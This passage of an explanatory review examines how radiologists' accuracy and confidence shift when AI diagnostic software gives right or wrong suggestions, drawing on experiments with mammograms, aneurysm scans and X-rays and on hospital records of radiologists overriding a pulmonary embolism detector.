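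The experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so we don't know how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists came from wrong suggestions lowering their accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) found that ten radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) matched the exact category chosen by experts in 46.6 percent of unaided readings. If the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment had done about as well without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. This is a rough estimate, and the split could easily be different because the two studies used different mammograms and readers.

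### False marks and missing marks

Software that marks locations on a scan can mark something harmless or miss a real abnormality. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is a study of false marks. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst, and MR angiography is a type of MRI that shows blood vessels. Nine radiologists read 20 of these scans twice, once with a commercial program and once without, at least four weeks apart. Each session mixed assisted and unassisted scans, so neither condition always came first.

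In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. These false marks were the program's own errors. In the other ten scans, it had marked at least one real aneurysm and made no false marks. Readers had to look at the AI marks before the original images. They rated each artery from "certainly no aneurysm" to "certainly an aneurysm" and recommended follow-up. The researchers measured the effect of the false marks by comparing each reader's opinion of the same spot with and without the mark.

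| Readers (three in each group) | "Certainly no aneurysm" without AI | The same rating with a false mark | MRI follow-ups advised without AI | MRI follow-ups advised with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| General radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. Most of the ratings that rose were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without AI, so the false marks also affected cases where the reader had little doubt. The extra follow-ups were MRI scans. Recommendations for catheter angiography, an invasive test, hardly changed (eight without AI, seven with it).

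The same program also helped the residents find all of the aneurysms, up from 69 percent without it. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81 to 66 percent, but with so few cases this change was not statistically significant. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan, and the drop was significant at every level of experience. The reference standard was the agreed opinion of two senior neuroradiologists, because catheter angiography was available for only one patient.

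Kim and colleagues did not select scans on which the program had missed an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very few, and showed little concern that it might miss one.

The main finding of *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study of breast cancer screening, concerned missed abnormalities. The researchers tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious regions with a score from 10 to 100. The set included mammograms of 14 cancers the program had missed and of 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

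For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also made fewer fixations per second with AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47. The trade magazine article *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that the readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. This fits the results, although a difference of 0.03 fixations per second is small next to a 32-point drop in sensitivity.

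Oddly, readers did better on the wrongly flagged women when they could see the AI's false flags, correctly clearing 39 percent of them, compared with 21 percent without AI. One possible reason is that some flags had low scores, which count as false alarms in the statistics but may reassure a reader who was already worried. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which six of ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram without AI. When they saw it again with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10, only two did.

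The order of the readings could also explain some of these changes. The reading with AI always came second, and if readers had become more reluctant to recall women by then, they would have cleared more healthy women and missed more cancers even without AI. Taib and colleagues had no group that read the mammograms twice unaided, so they could not measure this effect.

Kim's neuroradiologists and Taib's screening readers were experienced, and false marks did not lead either group to overdiagnose. Experts can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but they have no such prompt to examine a cancer that the AI left unmarked. It is too early to treat this as a rule, because in the chest X-ray data that Rajpurkar analysed, AI probabilities that were too high did more harm than probabilities that were too low by the same amount.

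### A box around the abnormality or a set of examples

The way an AI presents its answer affects how quickly people accept it. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment with 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. The advice came with either a local explanation, which was a box around the suspicious area, or a global explanation, which was a set of similar images from earlier patients.

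| | Diagnostic accuracy with a box | Diagnostic accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the small difference between the two explanations could easily have been chance. Based on these figures, physicians using an AI that is right 75 percent of the time would average 75.5 percent accuracy overall with boxes and 70.5 percent with examples.

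The boxes are a concern because they increased what the researchers called simple trust, roughly how fast a person accepts or rejects advice, even when the advice was wrong. The physicians spent about as long on wrong advice as on correct advice, which suggests that they did not check wrong advice more carefully.

When the advice was correct, boxes helped people who were not experts in the task more than examples did, but only when the AI expressed high confidence. Boxes helped experts only when the AI expressed low confidence. Experts also rated wrong advice as much less useful than correct advice, while non-experts saw less of a difference.

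### Reading the scan before seeing the AI output

In sequential reading, radiologists interpret the images themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. Pesapane recommends this to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, but the evidence that it works is weaker than the advice suggests. The reading order may also affect how jurors judge a missed finding.

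Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, cite mammography studies of older detection software in which a poor program made radiologists significantly less accurate when they could see its marks from the start (concurrent reading). In another study they cite, concurrent reading was faster but lowered sensitivity. They conclude that misuse is more likely with concurrent reading than with sequential reading, in which radiologists first read the images without the marks. However, the sensitivity result compares concurrent reading with using no software, so it does not show that sequential reading would have been better.

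Looking at the image before seeing the AI advice gives physicians little protection against wrong advice if they don't also commit to a diagnosis first. In the experiment with boxes and examples, physicians viewed each X-ray without the advice for as long as they wanted, but gave a diagnosis only after seeing the advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was only about 25 percent.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones gave their own answers before seeing any AI output. Radiographers take the images, and some in the UK also report on them, but none of these participants took part as radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of the arm or hand from three patients and said whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its yes/no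 diagnosis with a percentage confidence. They could change their answer after each step.

The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. When it was right, the participants' accuracy rose from 49.2 to 62.6 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3 to 57.5 percent, falling more among students (9.6 points) than among qualified radiographers (4.3 points). Rainey and colleagues report the gain, but not the loss, as statistically significant. Students said they changed their minds after the AI's diagnosis 32.7 percent of the time, and qualified radiographers said they did so 19.3 percent of the time.

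The five-point loss is far smaller than the losses in the mammography experiments, but sequential reading may not be the reason. The AI was visibly poor, and participants' average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 5 over three examinations. Many also took part on a phone, and their accuracy before they saw any AI output was close to chance.

Cîrlig and colleagues had ten residents rate 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw the images again, along with their first ratings and the output of a commercial program, and could revise their ratings. They changed 216 of the 2,230 ratings, or 9.7 percent. Of these changes, 60.6 percent brought the rating closer to the experts' and 37.0 percent took it further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only slightly, from 46.6 to 47.6 percent, but the residents gave a suspicious rating to 82.3 percent of the breasts that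 the experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0 percent.

The residents usually revised their ratings in the direction the AI suggested. When it flagged high suspicion, they raised 63 ratings and lowered three. When it flagged nothing, they lowered 67 and raised 12. In about a third of cases, they said they changed a rating because they trusted the AI over their first judgment. Slightly more often, they said the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked.

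The residents also became more confident when the AI agreed with them. In 325 readings they kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, mostly upwards, and in 83 percent of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. If the rating was wrong, the AI's agreement left the error in place and made the resident less likely to question it later. The residents did not do a second reading without AI, so some of the revisions and added confidence could have come from looking at the images again.

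Committing to an answer may also make people too reluctant to change it. The residents changed fewer than 10 percent of their ratings, even though more than half of the ratings did not match the experts' exact category. A fair test would randomly assign radiologists to see the same AI output before or after committing to an answer, and would count how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they follow incorrect advice.

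### How radiologists can underweight AI and still follow its errors

Radiologists' accuracy can fall sharply when an AI suggestion is wrong, but this does not prove that they trust the AI too much. Even a radiologist who gave the AI exactly the right weight would follow some wrong suggestions, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from correct ones. The drop in accuracy is therefore compatible with automation neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues observed when radiologists gave AI predictions only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

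Take the earlier example of an AI flag that multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9, again with no overlap in evidence, and suppose that the flag is wrong. The effect depends on how sure the radiologist was beforehand:

| Radiologist's own estimate | After the flag, at full weight | After the flag, at a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 88% | 59% |
| 20% | 69% | 30% |

A radiologist who treats whenever pneumonia is more likely than not will wrongly treat the first patient at either weight. A radiologist who underweights the AI will avoid wrongly treating the second patient, but would also ignore a correct flag for a patient who looked the same. Radiologists can therefore lose much of the benefit of good advice and still make errors because of bad advice, mainly on borderline scans.

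The residents fit this pattern. They changed 27.0 percent of the ratings they had made with a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6 percent of those made with the highest confidence.

Borderline cases cannot explain everything, because false marks in the aneurysm study mostly raised ratings for arteries that readers had confidently called normal. How much weight people give an AI probably also depends on the task and on what they know about the software. Agarwal's participants had seen the algorithm's performance figures, while those in the 2023 mammography experiment had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. BI-RADS also has only a few categories, and a small change in a reader's judgment can move a rating from one to the next.

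A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of over-reliance on AI and of "algorithmic aversion", the rejection of its advice. The same department could have both problems.

### From planted errors to hospital practice

Researchers need many wrong suggestions to measure their effect, so the AI in these experiments errs much more often than a hospital would accept.

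| Experiment | Where the suggestions came from | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct ones |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Researchers | 8 of 30 breasts |
| Boxes and examples, described by RSNA | Researchers | A quarter |
| Rainey and colleagues | Experimental AI | 9 of 21 examinations |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial AI | 10 of 20 scans |
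| Taib and colleagues | Commercial AI | 28 of 60 mammograms |

The results show what happens when the AI is wrong, and a hospital also needs to know how often that will be. If accuracy with correct and with wrong suggestions stays the same whatever the error rate, an AI lowers overall accuracy only when its share of wrong suggestions exceeds

(accuracy with correct suggestions − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with correct suggestions − accuracy with wrong suggestions)

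The inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment were about 60 percentage points more accurate when the AI's suggestion was right than when it was wrong. If they would have rated 50 percent of the mammograms correctly alone, the AI would improve their accuracy on average as long as fewer than about half of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have rated 75 percent correctly alone, that limit would fall to about 8 percent. The experiment has no unaided readings, so it can't show which case applies.

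An AI can therefore mislead people badly on some cases and still help overall. In another eye-tracking study, which RSNA also reported, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions.

The error rate may also change how radiologists respond to each error. They have good reason to doubt a tool that fails every third case, but may stop checking one that has been right for weeks. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI that performs well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Each error could then do more harm in hospitals than in experiments, although there would be fewer errors.

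Simulated suggestions can be wrong in ways that real software would not be, and participants may find such errors easier or harder to spot. Commercial software avoids this problem, but its errors are concentrated on scans that humans also find hard. Of the experiments in the table, only Kim's and Taib's used commercial software and had the same readers interpret the same scans without AI.

Disease is also far more common in these test sets. Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib's study showed cancer, compared with about 4 in 1,000 in the large US screening study by Lehman and colleagues. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists reading a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change how suspicious a mammogram must look before they recall the patient.

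The participants' answers did not affect any patients, so the participants may have taken less care than they would at work and relied more on the AI. But clinical practice adds its own pressure to follow the AI. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not yet establish how large or lasting the harm is.

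### Attempts to reduce the effect

None of the remedies tested in these experiments clearly reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. In the most direct attempt, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. In the first of two studies, one group saw only the AI's suggested category, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a list of features, such as the shape and margin of a mass, that had supposedly led to the suggestion. If explanations help people spot bad advice, the third group should have followed fewer wrong suggestions.

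The second study tried to change radiologists' attitudes by showing them a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both before they began. A fourth group watched no video. All four groups could open the full set of explanations. In both studies, radiologists followed correct and incorrect suggestions alike, even though the software hid each suggestion until they clicked to see it. Neither the explanations nor the videos did much to change that. The researchers describe this work as a pilot, and with 92 people split among seven groups, it had little chance of detecting a modest benefit.

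Explanations of the AI's output can lower accuracy. On X-rays with a real abnormality, the accuracy of Rainey's participants fell from 65.9 to 57.6 percent when they saw the heatmap alone, then rose to 72.4 percent when they saw the AI's diagnosis. A heatmap shows which area influenced the AI, but not whether the AI interpreted that area correctly.

Other remedies remain proposals. RSNA's account of the 2023 mammography experiment lists three that the experiment did not test: showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing how reliable the AI is on each case would at least give radiologists a reason to trust some of its outputs more than others. Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their software to miss fewer cancers and accept more false marks, since readers seem able to dismiss them. But mammograms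 with more marks take longer to read. In their study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled even physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. The training may still have reduced how much the advice misled them.

A small simulation suggests that specialist training may help radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3 percent of the time when the estimates were accurate and 45.3 percent when they were wrong. For residents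 in years four and five, who had all spent time training in breast imaging, the rate was 90.7 percent with accurate estimates and 89.3 percent with wrong ones.

The text described the lesion to these residents, so they did not have to find it in an image. A misleading risk estimate is easier to reject when the worrying features are written underneath it. Taib's readers had far more experience but still missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them. Atman and colleagues compared residents at different stages instead of assigning some to extra training, so the benefit could come from the breast imaging course or from the extra years of work.

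Practice with the same tool might teach radiologists when to doubt it, or might teach them to stop checking. Few trials could tell. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They split the effect of a tool at any given time into two parts:

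overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone first uses the tool. The habituation effect is the difference in outcomes between someone who has used it all along and someone using it for the first time. If an AI raised a radiologist's accuracy by 3 points on the first day but by only 1 point after six months, the habituation effect would be −2 points. An experiment lasting one afternoon would measure only the immediate effect of 3 points.

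Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect as the difference in performance between people whose tool has been taken away and people who never had it. Sánchez cites a possible example from colonoscopy. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could have caused the drop.

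Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects with trials that randomly assign people to use the tool throughout, never use it, or start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead switch the assistance on and off from one case to the next. This gives a biased estimate if people learn from the tool, because habits they form on the assisted cases carry over to the unassisted ones.

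## How often radiologists override AI in practice, and who is right

Hospital records can show how radiologists respond to AI over years of ordinary work, when the AI errs at its natural rate. Researchers can count overrides fairly easily from these records, but they need further evidence to tell whether the radiologist was right, because the only account of what a scan showed is usually the radiologist's own report.

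### Pulmonary embolism scans at eight hospital sites

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied one AI product used to detect pulmonary embolism at a large US academic health system. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30 percent of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of treated patients. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels look bright white. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for a dark gap in a vessel.

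The data cover 117,063 of these scans from 84,640 patients, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. The three largest sites, which account for three-quarters of the scans, installed the AI in August and September 2019. The other five installed it between July 2020 and July 2022. Of the 62,915 scans taken after installation, 53,880 have both an AI output and a diagnosis that the researchers extracted from the radiologist's report.

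The AI gives a yes/no answer. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading list and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator.

The alerts seldom changed the reading order, because the median radiologist had already opened the scan in 99.7 percent of cases. Radiologists typically began dictating as soon as they opened a scan and signed the report about 15 minutes later. Most alerts therefore arrived after the radiologist had started to form an opinion but before they had committed to one, which falls between concurrent and sequential reading.

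### What 96.7 percent agreement means

| | AI flags a clot | AI flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reports a clot | 8.92% | 1.57% | 10.49% |
| Radiologist reports no clot | 1.74% | 87.77% | 89.51% |
| Total | 10.66% | 89.34% | 100% |

The signed report matched the AI output on 96.7 percent of scans. Most patients had no clot, so a program that never flagged anything would have matched the reports on 89.5 percent. Chance agreement at the rates in the table would be 0.1049 × 0.1066 + 0.8951 × 0.8934 ≈ 0.8109, so Cohen's kappa is (0.9669 − 0.8109) / (1 − 0.8109), or about 0.82. That is strong agreement, far above the 0.20 in the earlier hypothetical example, but the 96.7 percent match rate overstates it. The report and the AI both found a clot on 73 percent of the scans where at least one of them did.

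Radiologists can agree strongly with AI without being influenced by it. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial Aidoc program on 3,316 scans that radiologists in Utrecht had already reported without AI. The reports and the program agreed on 97.1 percent of scans. Clots were about twice as common there as in the US data, so less of this agreement came from easy negatives, and kappa is about 0.91. The Utrecht radiologists, who never saw the AI output, thus agreed with it at least as well as the American radiologists who did, although the patients differed and the software may have too.

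Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative outputs more readily than its positive ones. Radiologists agreed with 97 percent of negative outputs and 84 percent of positive ones, on averages that count every radiologist equally. Counting every scan equally gives 98.2 and 83.7 percent.

The base rate can explain most of this gap, even if radiologists accept the AI's positive and negative results equally readily. Reading the table in the other direction shows nearly the same gap. The AI flagged 85 percent of the scans on which the radiologist reported a clot and left 98 percent of the others unflagged. Deference cannot explain that gap, because the AI did not have access to the reports. Agreement on negatives is higher because clear scans are common and mostly easy. Radiologists overrode the AI about equally often in each direction, rejecting roughly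 940 flags and reporting roughly 850 clots that it had not flagged.

*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports the same pattern at Northwell Health in New York. Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans. They agreed on 93.75 percent of positive scans and 98.18 percent of negative ones.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

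In the first year, radiologists at the eight sites rejected nearly 30 percent of the AI's flags. By the second year the rate had fallen to about 12 percent, and it then roughly levelled off. Over the same period, they reported clots on a steady 2 to 3 percent of the scans the AI did not flag.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations. Radiologists may have learned from what happened to their patients that the flags were usually right. They may have stopped checking the flags carefully, which would be automation bias. Or they may have felt pressure to report flagged findings, since a missed clot is harder to defend if the AI pointed it out. Learning should mainly lead radiologists to reject fewer correct flags, whereas automation bias would also lead them to reject fewer false ones. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations because it has no independent reference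 standard to show which flags were correct.

All three explanations imply that radiologists began to report clots they would previously have dismissed. The AI flagged 10.7 percent of scans, so accepting an extra 18 percent of its flags should have added nearly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. But radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.1 percent of scans before the AI and 10.3 percent afterwards, with no discernible shift in the monthly rate. This is only weak evidence against the three explanations, because the monthly rate varied between 7 and 14 percent, which could hide a two-point rise.

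An update that removed false alarms would lower the rejection rate even if radiologists judged flags exactly as before. Suppose an AI raises 1,000 flags, of which 700 are real clots and 300 are false alarms, and radiologists reject all the false alarms and nothing else. The rejection rate is 30 percent. If an update then removes 200 of the false alarms, radiologists reject 100 of 800 flags, or 12.5 percent, and diagnose the same number of clots, which would fit the steady diagnosis rate. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the product's core functionality as consistent throughout. The vendor did change the interface, integrating it more deeply with the reading list and image viewer, and that could have led radiologists to look at more of the AI's evidence. Plotting the share of scans flagged each year would show whether false alarms had become rarer.

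The yearly rates also do not follow a fixed group of radiologists. The data include 309 signing radiologists before the AI and 187 after it. The analysis measures time from the first installations in 2019, so sites that joined later affect the average only in later years. If radiologists at those sites rejected fewer flags from the start, the average would fall even if nobody changed their behaviour.

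The rise in the share of scans from emergency departments, from 56 to 75 percent, does not explain the fall in rejections. Rejections also fell among emergency scans alone, and radiologists rejected flags at similar rates on emergency scans (15.9 percent) and other scans (17.2 percent).

### How much radiologists differ

Some radiologists seem to reject half of the AI's flags, and others almost none. The 95th percentile of radiologists' rejection rates was about 65 percent in the first year, fell to 30 percent by year two, and rose to about 50 percent by year five. The median radiologist's rate fell from about 20 percent to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then gone back to judging more independently.

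Many of these rates are based on very few flags. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans read only 300 in total during the whole AI period, which at the average flag rate means less than one flag each. The next 41 saw about four flags each. If every radiologist's true rejection rate were 16 percent, about half of those who saw four flags would reject none, and about one in eight would reject at least two and so appear to reject half or more. Splitting the data by year leaves even fewer flags behind each rate. Radiologists surely differ, but chance probably produces much of the spread and could also produce the rebound.

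Averages over groups of radiologists are more reliable, and most of them differ little. The busiest quarter of radiologists read 77 percent of the scans and rejected 16.3 percent of flags, while each of the other three quarters rejected between 14.7 and 16.6 percent. Rejection rates did not vary significantly with years since medical school. Radiologists rejected 18.5 percent of flags on day shifts and 15.4 percent on night shifts, when fatigue might make them more deferential, but this difference was not significant either. Women rejected 11.6 percent of flags and men 18.0 percent, which is a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.037), but with so many characteristics tested, one such result could easily arise by chance.

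The logs also recorded when a radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's key image before signing the report. Dividing radiologists into four groups by how often they did this gave an uneven pattern:

| Share of alerts the radiologists hovered over | Share of flags they accepted |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

The differences are statistically significant (*p* = 0.029), with 38 or 39 radiologists in each group. The researchers suggest that radiologists who seldom hover may ignore the alerts and rely on their own reading, whereas those who hover most may inspect the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject it. But the hovering may result from doubt, because a radiologist who already distrusts a flag has more reason to look at it. Hovering is also a crude measure of attention, because the system logged every hover as lasting one minute and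 a radiologist can examine the same image in the ordinary viewer without touching the alert.

### Speed, volume and mortality

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI improved workflow without harming patients, because each radiologist read more scans while diagnostic speed and mortality stayed about the same. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they first appear.

The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a reported clot, whose scans the alerts should have prioritized, it rose by 0.39 hours (23 minutes). This interval includes the wait for the scanner, so a radiologist reading a few minutes faster would barely change it. Trials of turnaround time can measure the AI's effect on speed more directly.

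The average number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. Ten scans are a small part of a radiologist's monthly work, so this doesn't mean that overall output doubled. Demand was also growing long before the AI was introduced, from about 300 scans a month in 2013 to 900 in 2020, and fewer radiologists were signing the reports, so each would have read more even without AI. The study reports a 16 percent increase in total volume, but this understates how fast monthly volume grew because it compares 7.4 years before the AI with only 2.2 to 5.2 years after it, depending on the site.

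In the patient data, deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.34 to 5.13 percent, although the abstract describes mortality as unchanged. The increase of 0.79 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths within 90 days rose from 7.05 to 7.73 percent, and deaths within a year hardly changed. These figures can't show whether the AI was harmful or safe, because patients in the later period were slightly older, many more of them came through emergency departments, and the period included the Covid-19 pandemic.

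These are all before-and-after comparisons. The AI reached sites at different times, so a stronger design could compare sites that already had it with sites that did not yet. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects this way in later work.

### What follow-up scans can reveal

A second scan might seem to settle who was right about the first. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI output, 1,375 (3.8 percent) had another within 30 days, although a figure caption in the paper gives 4,095. Some of these patients had started with a disagreement:

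- When only the radiologist had reported a clot, both the radiologist and the AI found none on 54.2 percent of second scans. On 31.2 percent, again only the radiologist reported one, and on 14.6 percent both did.
- When only the AI had flagged a clot, both found none on 65.4 percent of second scans, and both found one on 30.8 percent.

The first result may overstate radiologists' errors by suggesting that they were wrong in more than half of the cases where they reported a clot and the AI did not. Patients with a reported clot normally receive blood thinners, so a clot that is gone weeks later may have dissolved. Clots disappeared even when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Of the patients for whom both originally found a clot, only 36.1 percent had a second scan on which both still found one.

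The second result is equally ambiguous. If the radiologist rejects the AI's flag but both later find a clot, it may have been there all along or may have formed since. The groups are also small. The published percentages fit 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second, so the 30.8 percent is probably eight people.

Patients who return for another scan are not typical either, because doctors rescan people who are still ill or have a worrying diagnosis. About 9 percent of patients with a clot that only the radiologist had reported came back within 30 days, compared with 3.5 percent of patients in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one.

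### Who was right when experts checked

A better way to find out who was right is to have experts examine the disputed scans or wait for a biopsy or later diagnosis. In Utrecht, two readers reviewed the 95 scans on which the report and the program disagreed, and a third settled the cases they could not agree on. Similar studies of three other tasks had very different results.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The software counts, measures and locates lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. Eighteen chest radiologists had written the reports with the AI output available, and one experienced chest radiologist then reviewed the discrepancies.

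*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI program on X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. Seven radiologists read the images without AI. The researchers then examined the places where at least five of the seven disagreed with the program, treating the joint opinion of two senior paediatric radiologists as the correct answer.

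In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. Women counted as healthy if a biopsy was benign or no cancer appeared within 24 months. The disagreements appear to be overrides, because the totals match the accuracy figures only for the session in which radiologists could see the AI output.

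| Study | Disagreements | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues (lung clots) | 95 of 3,316 scans | 25 | 69 |
| Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues (lung nodules) | 546 of 650 scans | 544 | at most 2 |
| Pauling and colleagues (children's fractures) | 86 places where most radiologists disagreed with the AI | 76 | 10 |
| Goh and colleagues (mammograms) | 1,537 of 8,500 readings | 565 | 972 |

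(The published totals for lung clots leave one case unaccounted for.)

#### What counts as a disagreement

The high disagreement rate for lung nodules comes partly from a strict definition of agreement. The report and the AI had to match on the presence, number, size and location of the nodules, so a radiologist who measured a nodule at 5 millimetres would count as disagreeing with software that measured it at 8, although both had found it. By this definition, radiologists and the AI disagreed on 84 percent of scans. The rate falls to 52 percent when counting only differences that could affect the patient's care, and to 28 percent when counting only those over the detection of an important nodule.

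Even the narrower figures may be too high. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues generally define an important nodule as at least 6 millimetres, but two of their published examples of important nodules that the AI missed measured 4 and 2 millimetres. For lung clots, the only question was whether the scan showed a clot, which leaves much less to disagree about.

#### Who did the reading, and who did the judging

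In the fracture study, a disagreement counted only when at least five radiologists opposed the AI. This gives the radiologists a large advantage, because one person's mistake can't decide the group's answer. If seven radiologists each had an 80 percent chance of answering a yes/no question correctly and made mistakes independently, an answer shared by at least five of them would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

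Individual radiologists did less well than the group when they disagreed with the same program. In a second session, the seven read the images again with the AI output. Each switched to the AI's answer on about 37 of the 336 images, and 83 percent of those switches were correct. Many of the switches removed a fracture the radiologist had wrongly reported the first time. A radiologist working alone might therefore learn something from a disagreement with this program, even though the program was usually wrong when it contradicted most of the group.

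In Singapore, the AI was right more often when it disagreed with less experienced readers. It was right in 55 percent of its disagreements with consultants, 63 percent with senior residents and 67 percent with junior residents.

It also matters who judges the disagreements. For lung nodules, a single radiologist, who was also one of the study's authors, judged them with the original report and the AI output in view. An expert who reads a colleague's report before looking at the scan may be more inclined to agree with it. This could not plausibly explain all 544 verdicts, but it makes the near-unanimous result less informative than it looks. The Utrecht reviewers could also see both, but they usually sided with the AI.

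#### Task and case mix

The Utrecht radiologists mostly erred by overlooking small clots. They missed 60, of which 46 were in the smallest branches the study distinguished, while the AI missed 23. Searching hundreds of images for a small clot suits software that examines every image the same way. But experts disagree most about the smallest clots, and Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note that doctors often overdiagnose them. Some of the 60 may therefore be less certain than a biopsy result.

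Another product for the same task erred in the opposite direction, with more false alarms than missed clots. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, the AI alone missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms. Radiologists alone missed 17 and raised 12, and radiologists using the AI missed 2 and raised 5. Aidoc's program had raised only 2 false alarms in Utrecht, so a radiologist who moved between the hospitals would need to be much more sceptical of this product's flags than of Aidoc's.

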